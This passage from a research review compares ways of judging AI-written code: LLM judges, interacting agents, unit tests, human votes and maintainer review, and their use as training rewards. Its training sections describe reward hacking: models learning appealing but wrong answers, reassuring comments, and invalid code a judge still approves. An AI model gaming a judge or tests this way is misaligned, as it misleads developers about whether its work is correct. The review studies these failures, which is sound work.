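Li and colleagues also varied the information they gave five judges for comparing two pages. With code alone, the judges matched 64.5% to 69.6% of the labels. Adding a screenshot of the opening page raised agreement by only 0.3 to 2.6 points, while removing the code lowered it by 3.7 to 10.7 points. When the judges graded pages one at a time, three of the five did slightly better without the screenshot.

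These gains are much smaller than those in the experiments described earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, gained 1.7 points here and 7.5 in BigCodeReward. The filtering may explain part of the difference. Before judging began, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check screenshots of the pages and discarded pairs in which it detected a blank page or an error. This removed the pairs in which a screenshot would have helped that judge most. BigCodeReward also changed the judges' instructions along with the evidence, which could have inflated its gains.

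### Two kinds of mistake about what works

People had established which of the 502 small tasks were possible, so these tasks allow a closer check of the executor. An agent tried each task, two language models read the code, and all three answered whether the task was possible. The table gives the precision and recall of their "yes" answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
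| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% |

The agent and GPT-4.1 each got 377 tasks right, but they mostly made opposite mistakes. Based on the published rates, GPT-4.1 accepted about 97 of the 223 impossible tasks, presumably because it found code that seemed to perform them. The agent accepted only about 42, but it rejected 83 of the 279 tasks that worked. In one case, it overlooked a "regenerate" button in the screenshot and concluded that the task was impossible.

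The agent's low recall need not ruin a comparison between two pages. Let $r$ be the share of working features that a judge accepts and $f$ the share of broken ones. If a share $q$ of a page's features work, its expected score is

$$s = f + (r - f)\,q$$

The factor $r - f$ is 0.51 for the agent and 0.46 for GPT-4.1. If 80% of one page's features work and 60% of another's do, the agent's scores for the two pages will differ by about 10 points on average, and GPT-4.1's by about 9. So on tasks like these, the agent separates good pages from bad ones at least as well as GPT-4.1 does.

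The comparison goes wrong when the agent has more trouble operating one page than the other. A calendar that lets users drag events to a new day may be better than a plain form, but an agent that can't drag accurately will mark it down. *GUITester* (2026), which describes agents that look for defects in apps, found that they sometimes reported a page as defective when it only took six or seven seconds to load. It also notes that no existing agent could zoom in on a share-price chart, a routine gesture in a trading app.

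Li and colleagues combined the two kinds of judge. Language models assessed the page's purpose and visible elements, and a behaviour counted as working if either the model or the agent accepted it. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a gain of about eight pairs in each case, which is too few to establish an improvement. This rule can accept working features that the agent failed to operate, but it also accepts every broken feature that the language model accepted. Requiring both to accept a behaviour would reject more broken features, but also more working ones.

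### Adding interaction to code

Chi and colleagues (October 2026) instead added interaction traces to the judge's other inputs, which always included the request and usually the code. An agent explored each website separately, and the judge then compared the two traces. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average across the two orders.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on the 6,858 Code Arena votes was 65.6% with code alone, 67.6% with code and a screenshot of the landing page, and 69.1% with iterative interaction as well. The screenshot added 2.0 points, and the interaction added another 1.5, or about 100 more correct verdicts.

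GPT 5.6 Luna's results did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. It was already strong with code alone and got worse with even one screenshot. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is optimised for code and uses images poorly. The same model also served as the agent, so a model that can operate a website evidently can't always judge a recording of it.

Chi and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 earlier votes. Their introduction reports an improvement from 68.2% to 70.2% with interaction, while their results section gives 69.7% for a model that reads the full code and 70.8% for their best model. They don't reconcile the two sets of figures, so the gain is between one and two points. This may understate the value of the interaction traces, because they take up much of the model's limited input. About 60% of websites reached the input limit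 with traces, compared with 10% with code alone, so some of the code may have been lost.

A further study, limited to 3,327 pairs of games, repeated the comparison with reward models of three sizes:

| Parameters | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| 9 billion | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| 27 billion | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

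The gain over code alone is small but consistent. The smallest model with interaction did slightly better than the largest one with code alone.

Chi and colleagues did not have other people re-judge the votes, so it is unclear how close this comes to the best possible score. The nearest comparison is from WebDevJudge, where experts without a checklist matched 77.4% of the original votes on working pages, excluding ties. If people would match Code Arena's votes at a similar rate, interaction closed roughly a third of the gap between Gemini's 65.6% and what a careful person could achieve.

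### Which programs and which recordings

Interaction produced the largest average gains over code and a screenshot in simulations (2.8 points) and games (1.7 points), where movement matters most. Chi and colleagues made 28 comparisons across seven categories of website and four ways of judging. Interaction was significantly better in 14, significantly worse in one, and made no clear difference in the other 13. Chance would produce only about one or two significant results in 28, so the benefit is real, but it does not extend to every kind of website.

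The more costly the strategy, the more accurate the judgments. Among reward models that were not given the code, accuracy was 68.0% with random interaction, 69.0% with one-shot and 70.1% with iterative. These figures come from one selected model per strategy, so the one-point differences are approximate. The results also count against the argument in *The Verification Horizon* that accumulating errors make step-by-step agents unreliable, at least for Chi and colleagues' agent and sessions of 30 actions, though the paper's argument about cost still holds.

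In further tests on games, adding only the written list of actions and reasons to the code made almost no difference to accuracy (68.7% compared with 68.6%), while adding the video without the text raised it to 70.2%. When the judges saw no code, accuracy was 64.4% with the first frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. The first four frames span less than a second. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing whether and how the game responded. Using a sharper screenshot didn't improve accuracy.

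Poor recordings can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no recordings. When Chi and colleagues gave the trained models recordings made by a weaker agent, accuracy fell by about three points, leaving all three model sizes less accurate than they had been with code alone. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models were trained on the better agent's recordings. Still, the result suggests that an agent can fail to help simply because it doesn't get far enough into the program. If it never gets past a game's title screen, the judge may evaluate the game as if it had nothing else to offer.

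### Checking requirements in games

Interaction helped more when the judge had to find out what worked. Chi and colleagues collected 412 requirements from conversations in which people asked an agent to build a game. For example, a complaint about falling through platforms became the requirement that the player must be able to stand on them. GPT 5.6 Luna drafted the labels and a person checked them. The versions tested failed 323 requirements and met 89.

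The headline result is an improvement from 77.0% for an agent that only inspected the code to 81.6% for one that also played the game. At first sight this is unimpressive, since a judge that always answered "broken" would be right on 323 of 412 requirements, or 78.4%. But the published percentages are averages of two rates:

$$\frac{71.1 + 92.1}{2} = 81.6 \qquad \frac{63.0 + 91.0}{2} = 77.0$$

In each sum, the first number is the percentage of broken requirements that the judge identified correctly, and the second is the same percentage for working requirements. On this measure, known as balanced accuracy, always answering "broken" scores 50%. Plain accuracy is about 75.6% with interaction and 69.1% without. Both are lower than the 78.4% that always answering "broken" would score, but a judge that marks every feature as broken doesn't help a developer find what to fix.

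Nearly all the improvement came from broken requirements, of which the interacting judge caught about 26 more. It also improved with the agent's ability, from 65.2% of broken requirements with GPT 5.6 Luna to 71.1% with GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family. Calculating the same rates for WebDevJudge's 502 tasks allows a rough comparison:

| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features caught | Balanced accuracy |
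|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, web pages, no code | 70.3% | 81.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4.1, web pages, code only | 90.0% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, games, code and interaction | 92.1% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Code-only agent, games | 91.0% | 63.0% | 77.0% |

The older interacting judge's main weakness was rejecting features that worked, which the newer one rarely did. Better agents may be the reason, but access to the code must also help, because an agent that can't find a button can check the code to see whether it exists.

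The labels favour the judge that plays the game, because every requirement came from something a player noticed while playing. A sample of faults that programmers found by reading the code would probably favour the other judge. Both judges were also given the requirements, and both had difficulty when they had to find the broken ones themselves.

Preference is harder to predict because a program that works can still be tiresome to use. *FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used agents to check individual features and to imitate first-time users. The agents agreed with people more about the features than about ease of use. The paper also found that poor usability in weaker models' programs came mainly from broken functions, while in stronger models' programs it came mainly from design flaws such as awkward navigation. As models improve, catching failures may therefore become less useful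 for predicting which program people prefer. Agents may not be good substitutes for users in judging ease of use. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) warns that the agents' training data do not explicitly model real human behaviour, so the agents can predict it wrongly.

### Why the two studies disagree

WebDevJudge's agent did worse than language models reading the code, while adding an agent in Chi and colleagues' study improved on reading the code alone. The studies differ too much for these results to contradict each other. WebDevJudge replaced the code with evidence from a 2025 agent and graded each page separately against a checklist. Chi and colleagues kept the code, added a newer agent's recording, and had the judge compare both websites at once. In WebDevJudge, switching from comparison to separate grading was enough by itself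 to lower GPT-4.1's score by 9.5 points.

The two studies also handle ties differently. Ties make up 109 of WebDevJudge's 654 labels, while Chi and colleagues removed all ties. Without ties, GPT-4.1 matched 83.5% of WebDevJudge's labels, compared with 69.1% for Gemini 3 Flash on Code Arena. These percentages can't show which judge is better, because WebDevJudge's labels came from experts who followed common rules, while each Code Arena vote was one visitor's choice between two newer and perhaps more similar websites.

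One could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the method by running a current agent on WebDevJudge's pairs, then giving its recordings and the code to a judge that compares both pages. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that gathered scores for five agent-based judges on three benchmarks, also found uneven gains on preference-based benchmarks.

Both studies filtered out programs that failed to build or deploy, which probably makes running the code look less useful than it is. As an invented example, if one program failed to start in 10% of pairs, and running the code raised accuracy on those pairs from 60% to 95%, a gain of 3.5 points on the other pairs would become about 6.7 points overall. This extra gain would come from execution in general, though, since a judge can detect such failures from an error log or a blank screenshot without an agent.

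*Interaction-as-a-Judge* lists Arena as an affiliation for seven of its nine authors, and the votes come from Arena's own platform, so the company has an interest in showing that the votes are useful and predictable. The votes all date from July 2026 and exclude the EU, the UK and several other European countries. Chi and colleagues released 6,390 of the 6,858 pairs, so outsiders can repeat the tests with LLM judges, but the votes that trained the reward model remain private.

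## Passing tests compared with being preferred

An agent may need 30 model calls to try out one program, while a unit test usually runs in a fraction of a second. If test results predicted which programs people choose, evaluators could skip the agents, the screenshots and most of the voting. Researchers have checked whether they do by comparing rankings of models and by having people review code that had already passed its tests.

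### Rankings from votes and from tests

Zhuo and colleagues compared BigCodeArena's ranking of ten models with several existing leaderboards. One of these, BigCodeBench, uses unit tests on 1,140 Python tasks, while the others use votes.

| Leaderboard | Basis of the ranking | Correlation with BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding requests only | Votes on chat answers, with no sandbox | 0.68 |
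| WebDev Arena, against BigCodeArena's Core Web votes only | Votes on running web apps | 0.68 |
| WebDev Arena, against all BigCodeArena votes | Votes on running web apps | 0.50 |
| BigCodeBench | Unit tests | 0.43 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ models, and there are no ties, then

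$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. With so few models, a single one can change the correlation a lot. Suppose two rankings of ten models are identical except that the leader of one comes last in the other. That model adds 81 to the sum of squared rank differences and the other nine add 1 each, so the correlation drops from 1 to 0.45, about the value for BigCodeBench.

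With ten models, a coefficient below about 0.65 is not significant at the 5% level. The two values of 0.68 are significant only if all ten models appear on both leaderboards, because with nine the threshold rises to 0.70. Zhuo and colleagues don't state how many models appear on both. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.3 to 0.8 for the BigCodeBench figure and from just above zero to 0.9 for the figures of 0.68. These results are compatible with tests predicting votes as well as other votes do, or hardly predicting them at all.

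Zhuo and colleagues attribute the low figure for BigCodeBench to its restriction to Python. The WebDev Arena figures support the idea that the choice of tasks matters. Voters there also try running programs, but unless the comparison is limited to similar tasks, their ranking is barely closer to BigCodeArena's than BigCodeBench's test-based ranking is. Chatbot Arena's coding voters have no sandbox, and their ranking is as close to BigCodeArena's as any. These figures show no sign that running code before voting changes the order of the models, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

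Rankings from Copilot Arena, where developers choose between short completions inside their own projects, agree less with test results. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-IF* that these rankings have weak or negative correlations with test scores on popular benchmarks.

### How much a pass can predict

A test result can only decide between two programs if one passes and the other fails. Suppose that models $i$ and $j$ pass independently with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. Suppose also that people always prefer a passing program to a failing one, and otherwise choose either program equally often. The probability that $i$ wins the vote is then

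$$p_i(1-p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_i - p_j}{2}$$

If voters always chose a working program over a broken one and otherwise picked at random, a model that passes 90% of the time would win 55% of its votes against one that passes 80% of the time, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If both models pass 90% of the time, only 18% of the pairs contain one passing and one failing program. Someone predicting votes from test results would have to guess on the other 82% and would be right only 59% of the time overall. If both models passed 50% of the time, the predictions would be right 75% of the time.

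Real models tend to fail the same difficult problems, which leaves even fewer pairs in which one answer passes a test and the other fails. As models improve, tests therefore predict votes less well unless the tests also get harder.

### The Qwen team's CodeArena

*Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeArena, a benchmark that shows how far models with similar test scores can differ on other measures. It is unrelated to the voting site Code Arena. Four annotators wrote the requests, basing them on online questions, and four senior developers checked them. The final set has 397 requests in 44 programming languages, and many of the requests are unsuitable for unit tests.

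Despite the paper's title, GPT-4o judged the answers instead of people, because human votes would have cost too much. It compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, in both orders. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) therefore describes CodeArena as a measure of human preference only "if LLM judgment can reflect the human preference".

| Model | HumanEval tests passed | Comparisons won on CodeArena |
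|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 92.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 92.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-SynCoder | 92.7% | 49.2% |

The last two models in the table have the same size and the same HumanEval score, but their win rates differ by almost 20 points. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passes fewer tests than either but wins more often. Thirteen models in the paper scored above 85% on HumanEval. Excluding one whose published win and tie rates add up to more than 100%, the Spearman correlation between HumanEval scores and CodeArena wins for the other twelve is about 0.47, which is not statistically significant.

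Yang and colleagues suggest that some open models lose because they return bare code or explain it less fully than their competitors do. This is plausible, but GPT-4o, the judge, may also have exaggerated the difference. Mittal and colleagues found that LLM judges gave explanations more weight than developers did when comparing chat answers. CodeArena therefore shows a gap between test results and GPT-4o's preferences, but the gap may be smaller for human preferences.

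### Adding instructions to the tests

In *Vibe Checker*, which first appeared in October 2025, Zhong and colleagues looked for something that tests miss but software can still check automatically. The title refers to the "vibe check" in which a user decides whether code feels right. They proposed that this decision depends partly on whether the code follows instructions about how to write it. In their simplified example, a user asks for a function that uses a loop to return Fibonacci numbers. A recursive function, which calls itself instead of looping, returns the right numbers and passes the tests, but isn't what the user asked for.

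The researchers began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a tool that checks the style of Python code, and added some of their own about documentation. They reduced these to 30 instructions, each with an automatic check. One limits the length of a line, for example, and another limits the number of branches in a function. A language model then attached suitable instructions to the BigCodeBench tasks and to 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models and combined two scores for each:

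$$S = \alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func}$$

Func is the share of the original tasks whose tests the model passed in one attempt. IF is the share of tasks on which it followed a single added instruction. The researchers combined the two scores, varying the weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and correlated the combined score with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, which come from more than 800,000 votes.

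A weighted mixture of the instruction-following and test scores predicted the ratings better than either score alone. On BigCodeBench, Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was highest with 40% of the weight on instruction following, while Spearman correlation was highest with 70%. The best mixtures were similar on the contest problems. Zhong and colleagues plot the correlations as curves and quantify only one comparison in the text. On BigCodeBench, instruction following alone had a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher than tests alone. Tests alone did clearly better than instruction following alone on the contest problems.

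BigCodeBench barely separates strong models, which may be one reason for the reversal. The seven leading models in the study passed between 46.5% and 52.3% of its tasks, and GPT-5 came last among them. The same models scored between 63.6% and 85.3% on the contest problems. BigCodeBench's weak correlation with BigCodeArena may therefore be due more to its particular set of tests than to testing in general.

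The best weight depends partly on how widely each score varies, so it doesn't measure how much people care about instructions. The researchers also chose it using the same ratings they were trying to predict. Because the candidate weights include 0 and 1, the best mixture can't do worse than either score alone, and the study had no separate group of models to confirm the improvement. The LMArena voters hadn't given the added instructions, so a model's ability to keep its lines short may correlate with other qualities they liked. They also had no sandbox, so the study doesn't show whether the same mixture would predict votes from people who had run the code.

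### Patches that pass and maintainers who would reject them

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed individual patches (proposed changes to existing software) rather than averaging over thousands of answers as leaderboards do. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

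METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other code-quality problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch.

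One task shows why code can pass its tests and still be unfinished. It asked for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The 26 test cases covered ordinary words, Hindi and Chinese text, family emojis made of several characters, and positions counted from the end. They could check whether the function cut in the right place, but not whether a newcomer could understand its documentation.

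Four passing patches are far too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects and knew where the patches came from. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study by METR. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

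The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, as they normally would, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests. They accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore divided all the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

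These differences apply to all 95 problems, including those where a model failed the tests. The models passed on about 56% of the problems on average, so the unadjusted difference implies that maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%. They would therefore have accepted a little under 40% of the passing AI patches as submitted, compared with 68% of the human ones. After the adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

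For each rejection, maintainers gave a main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had many fewer test failures and more patches whose only serious fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

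Models may also rank differently by maintainers' decisions than by test results. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on tests and eight minutes based on maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 had the second-longest horizon of the five models based on tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for the shortest based on maintainers' decisions, at two minutes. The exact values are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data.

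Some of the gap depends on who reviewed the patches. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the individual reviewer was strict. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so later models may do better.

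The maintainers worked without the projects' automatic checks, which METR couldn't keep active on old versions of the code, so they must have relied heavily on reading the code. When a maintainer concluded that a passing patch didn't solve the problem, they may have noticed a case that the tests missed, or they may have misread the code.

METR also looked for the opposite error, a good patch that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. OpenAI found flawed tests far more often in its audit, but it audited only problems that models often failed. METR's sample was small and not random, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are across the whole benchmark.

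### When the tests are right

Some of these disagreements arise because the tests are incomplete. A patch that passes but breaks another part of the project has the kind of fault tests are meant to catch, and a maintainer who rejects it has correctly identified a fault that the tests missed. More and better tests would bring test results closer to maintainers' judgments.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't help where people care about something else, such as clarity or appearance. Style checks like those of Zhong and colleagues can cover some of these preferences. On BigCodeBench tasks with five added instructions, their seven leading models followed at least 96% of the instructions about error handling but only 52% to 81% of those about documentation. Documentation was also a weakness of the patches in METR's first review. Other preferences are harder to turn into a check. The BigCodeArena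 visitor who wanted more emojis and brighter colours in an event planner could reasonably have disliked a version that passed every functional test.

Correctness and style can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five style instructions to each task, the models' pass rates fell on average by about 6% of their original level. So a person who prefers the neater program may sometimes get the less correct one.

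People can also choose a program that is attractive but wrong. For example, one loan calculator might have a polished design and an error in its interest formula, while another is plain but correct. A visitor who takes only a quick look, as most did on BigCodeArena, may enter one loan, see a believable monthly payment and vote for the polished calculator. A test that compares the payments with known answers would catch the error and be a better guide to which calculator the visitor should use.

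None of these studies counted how often people vote for the faulty program. Researchers could do so with BigCodeArena's problem-solving requests, many of which should have answers that a test can verify. They would write thorough tests for each request, select the pairs in which exactly one program passes, and count the votes for the one that fails. Someone would have to check each failure by hand, because the tests could be wrong. The voters could then see the failing case and vote again. Those who changed their minds had misjudged what the program did, while those who didn't may have had a good reason to accept the fault.

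The answer would affect how evaluators should combine the two kinds of evidence. A weighted average, such as the one Zhong and colleagues used, allows good style to make up for failed tests. This may predict votes well, but it could rank the polished loan calculator above the correct one. Evaluators could instead require programs to pass before comparing them by preference. That suits a calculator better than a photo gallery, because few of a gallery's important qualities have a right answer. It also requires reliable tests, since a flawed test would exclude a working program before anyone saw it.

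## Training on rewards from running code or from reading it

If evaluators only rank finished programs, a judging mistake misplaces one program. But developers also use these scores to train the models that write the programs, so a mistake can change what a model writes next. A judge that prefers the polished loan calculator with the wrong interest formula will teach the model to write more calculators like it.

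Many developers do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each request, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

### How training magnifies a judge's mistakes

A simplified model of training shows the problem. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the untrained model gives answer $y$, let $R(y)$ be the reward for that answer, and let $s$ measure how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The trained model then gives answer $y$ with probability

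$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{sR(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{sR(y')}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a model's answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and 69% are plainly wrong and get 0. The last 1% are also wrong, but the judge misses the errors and gives extra credit for tidy comments, so they get 1.2.

| Strength of training $s$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but appealing | Average reward |
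|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 8% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 1.04 |
| 20 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 1.13 |

The flawed judge is very useful at first. With further training, appealing wrong answers replace correct ones while the average reward keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the reward will think the model is still improving. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, cites earlier research in which optimising a learned scorer raised its score while true quality fell.

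The damage in this example comes from the extra 0.2 the judge gives appealing wrong answers. If it gave them exactly 1, correct answers would stay 30 times as common, and the wrong ones would never exceed about 3%. Judging mistakes unrelated to an answer's features mostly slow training down.

Pass-or-fail unit tests have an advantage here, but only if they accept all correct code. They then never reward a faulty program more than a correct one, even when they miss a fault. Training on them can still do harm when correct answers are rare and the model easily finds a shortcut that passes.

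### Where the reward comes from

| Reward | What each new request needs | Runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Tests with known answers | Yes |
| LLM judge | A prompt, sometimes with a reference solution | No |
| Reward model that reads code | Nothing extra | No |
| Reward model given interaction traces | A browser and a way to choose actions | Yes |

A reward model learns from examples labeled by people or by tests. A model that never runs code may therefore have learned to predict correctness entirely from the results of earlier test runs.

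None of the studies below had people vote on the programs the trained models wrote. Most measured success with tests, and one used automatic judges. They provide little direct evidence about human preference, especially since maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass their tests.

### How well judges recognise working code by reading it

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges make mistakes before anyone trains a model against them. They had language models solve 1,055 programming-contest problems and ran the answers against the problems' tests. They then paired an answer that passed every test with one that failed at least one, and asked 26 judges to pick the correct answer without running either. The benchmark also covers repairs to faulty code and predictions of what a test should output, bringing the total to 5,352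 pairs. Tests determine the correct answer in every pair, and guessing would be right half the time.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct program in 82.0% of the 2,103 code-generation pairs, compared with 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering were better judges, and even the small Qwen3-8B, at 71.2%, beat several larger models trained specifically for judging. AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model trained on code, scored 54.0%.

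These pairs are deliberately hard, because strong models wrote the answers and their errors are subtle. Many of the judges are also more than a year old.

Reinforcement learning often requires more than a choice between two answers. In another test, a judge had to prefer a correct answer to every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the answers, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet did almost as poorly on Gemini's answers (44.3%), so Gemini's low score on its own answers is probably because their errors are harder to spot rather than because it favours its own work. Errors may also become harder for a judge to spot as the model being trained improves.

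Scoring programs one at a time, as many reward functions do, was less informative. Ten open models gave both programs the same score out of five in 37% to 60% of the pairs. When the scores are equal, training on them does not favor the correct program.

Judges also relied on things that don't affect whether code works. Swapping the order of the programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. When Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from the code, 12 judges averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 70.3% with comments and 71.4% with the model's whole response. The text around the code evidently contains useful hints, but a model in training could learn to write reassuring comments whether or not the code works. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also found that variable names and misleading comments could sway judges.

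Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that LLM judges kept their biases even when prompted to write test cases before scoring.

### Labels for individual functions

If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, a test of the whole program marks all four as failures. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the training feedback more precise by testing each function separately.

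The researchers started with contest problems that had known solutions. A large coding model rewrote each solution as several small functions and produced test inputs for each one. Running the correct functions on these inputs gave the expected outputs. The model in training then received the outline of the program and filled in the functions. To label one of its functions, the researchers replaced only the matching function in the correct program and ran that function's tests.

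Their training method builds on KTO, which learns from answers marked simply as good or bad. It adds a penalty for the individual functions to the usual penalty for the whole program:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{program}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{functions}}$$

The best results came with $\lambda = 1$. The method can mark a function as bad even if the whole program passes its tests. In one scheduling problem, for example, a function calculated the minimum number of time slots but left out the requirement that there be at least as many slots as tasks. The function's own tests caught this error, which the program's original tests had missed.

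To check the labels, Nechnech and colleagues took failed programs and replaced the functions labelled faulty with correct versions. This fixed 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions labelled correct fixed 1.2%, and replacing randomly chosen ones fixed 32.9%. The generated tests can still miss errors. For a problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only surviving test used an empty input, so a wrong function got a passing label.

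The researchers then tested whether an LLM judge could supply the labels instead. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the code and tests for 88,469 functions and asked it whether each function would pass. Its answers matched the actual runs for 73.2% of the functions. It correctly identified 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed.

The 73.2% is almost exactly the average of the other two figures, which implies that the sample contained about as many passing functions as failing ones. In the model's training data, about 2.5 functions passed for every one that failed. If the judge's accuracy on passing functions and on failing functions stayed the same, overall agreement on that mix would fall to about 64%. For every 100 failing functions, the judge would correctly reject 94, but it would also reject about 120 working ones, so more than half of its "fail" labels would penalize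 the model for correct code.

Nechnech and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, using the judge's labels on its functions. They kept the tests for whole programs, so the judge's labels were only part of the training signal.

| Training labels | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Whole-program tests | 11.5% | 11.6% |
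| Whole-program tests and function tests | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Whole-program tests and the judge's function labels | 9.5% | 11.2% |

On BigCodeBench Hard, the judge's labels cancelled the benefit of the whole-program tests and left the model slightly worse than before training. The benchmark has only 148 tasks, though, and the last two rows differ by five of them. The advantage of function tests over whole-program tests held up in three repeated runs, but Nechnech and colleagues report only one result for the judge's labels. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the labels did no harm.

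Tests determined both the labels and the final scores here. The judge also had the unusual task of predicting the results of tests it could see, which is closer to simulating execution than to deciding whether a program is good. A stronger model might do this much better than GPT-5.4 mini. More generally, evaluators should check a judge's errors on working and faulty code separately, because a single agreement figure can hide the fact that a judge rejects almost all code that is hard for it to assess.

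### A judge that accepted code Python could not read

Fetanat's replay study shows the opposite error, a judge that accepts too much. He used 421 short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP and three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained on rewards from tests, and one trained on rewards from a strong LLM judge. An earlier study had saved 32 answers per problem from each version, and Fetanat generated 128 new answers per problem with the trained versions.

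Under 1% of the earlier answers from each version contained invalid Python. In the new run, the original model stayed at 0.4%, but the test-trained version rose to 63.0% and the judge-trained version to 66.9%. Nearly all the errors were extra or mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. One such error stops the whole program from running.

The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the problem, a correct reference solution and the answer. It still approved 60.6% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers, compared with 83.4% of its valid ones. Fetanat compared the three versions by pass@k twice, once counting an answer as a success if the judge approved it and once if it passed the tests.

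| Version | Judge, $k=1$ | Tests, $k=1$ | Judge, $k=128$ | Tests, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 33.7% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on tests | 67.5% | 12.4% | 95.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on the judge | 68.1% | 11.4% | 96.4% | 28.3% |

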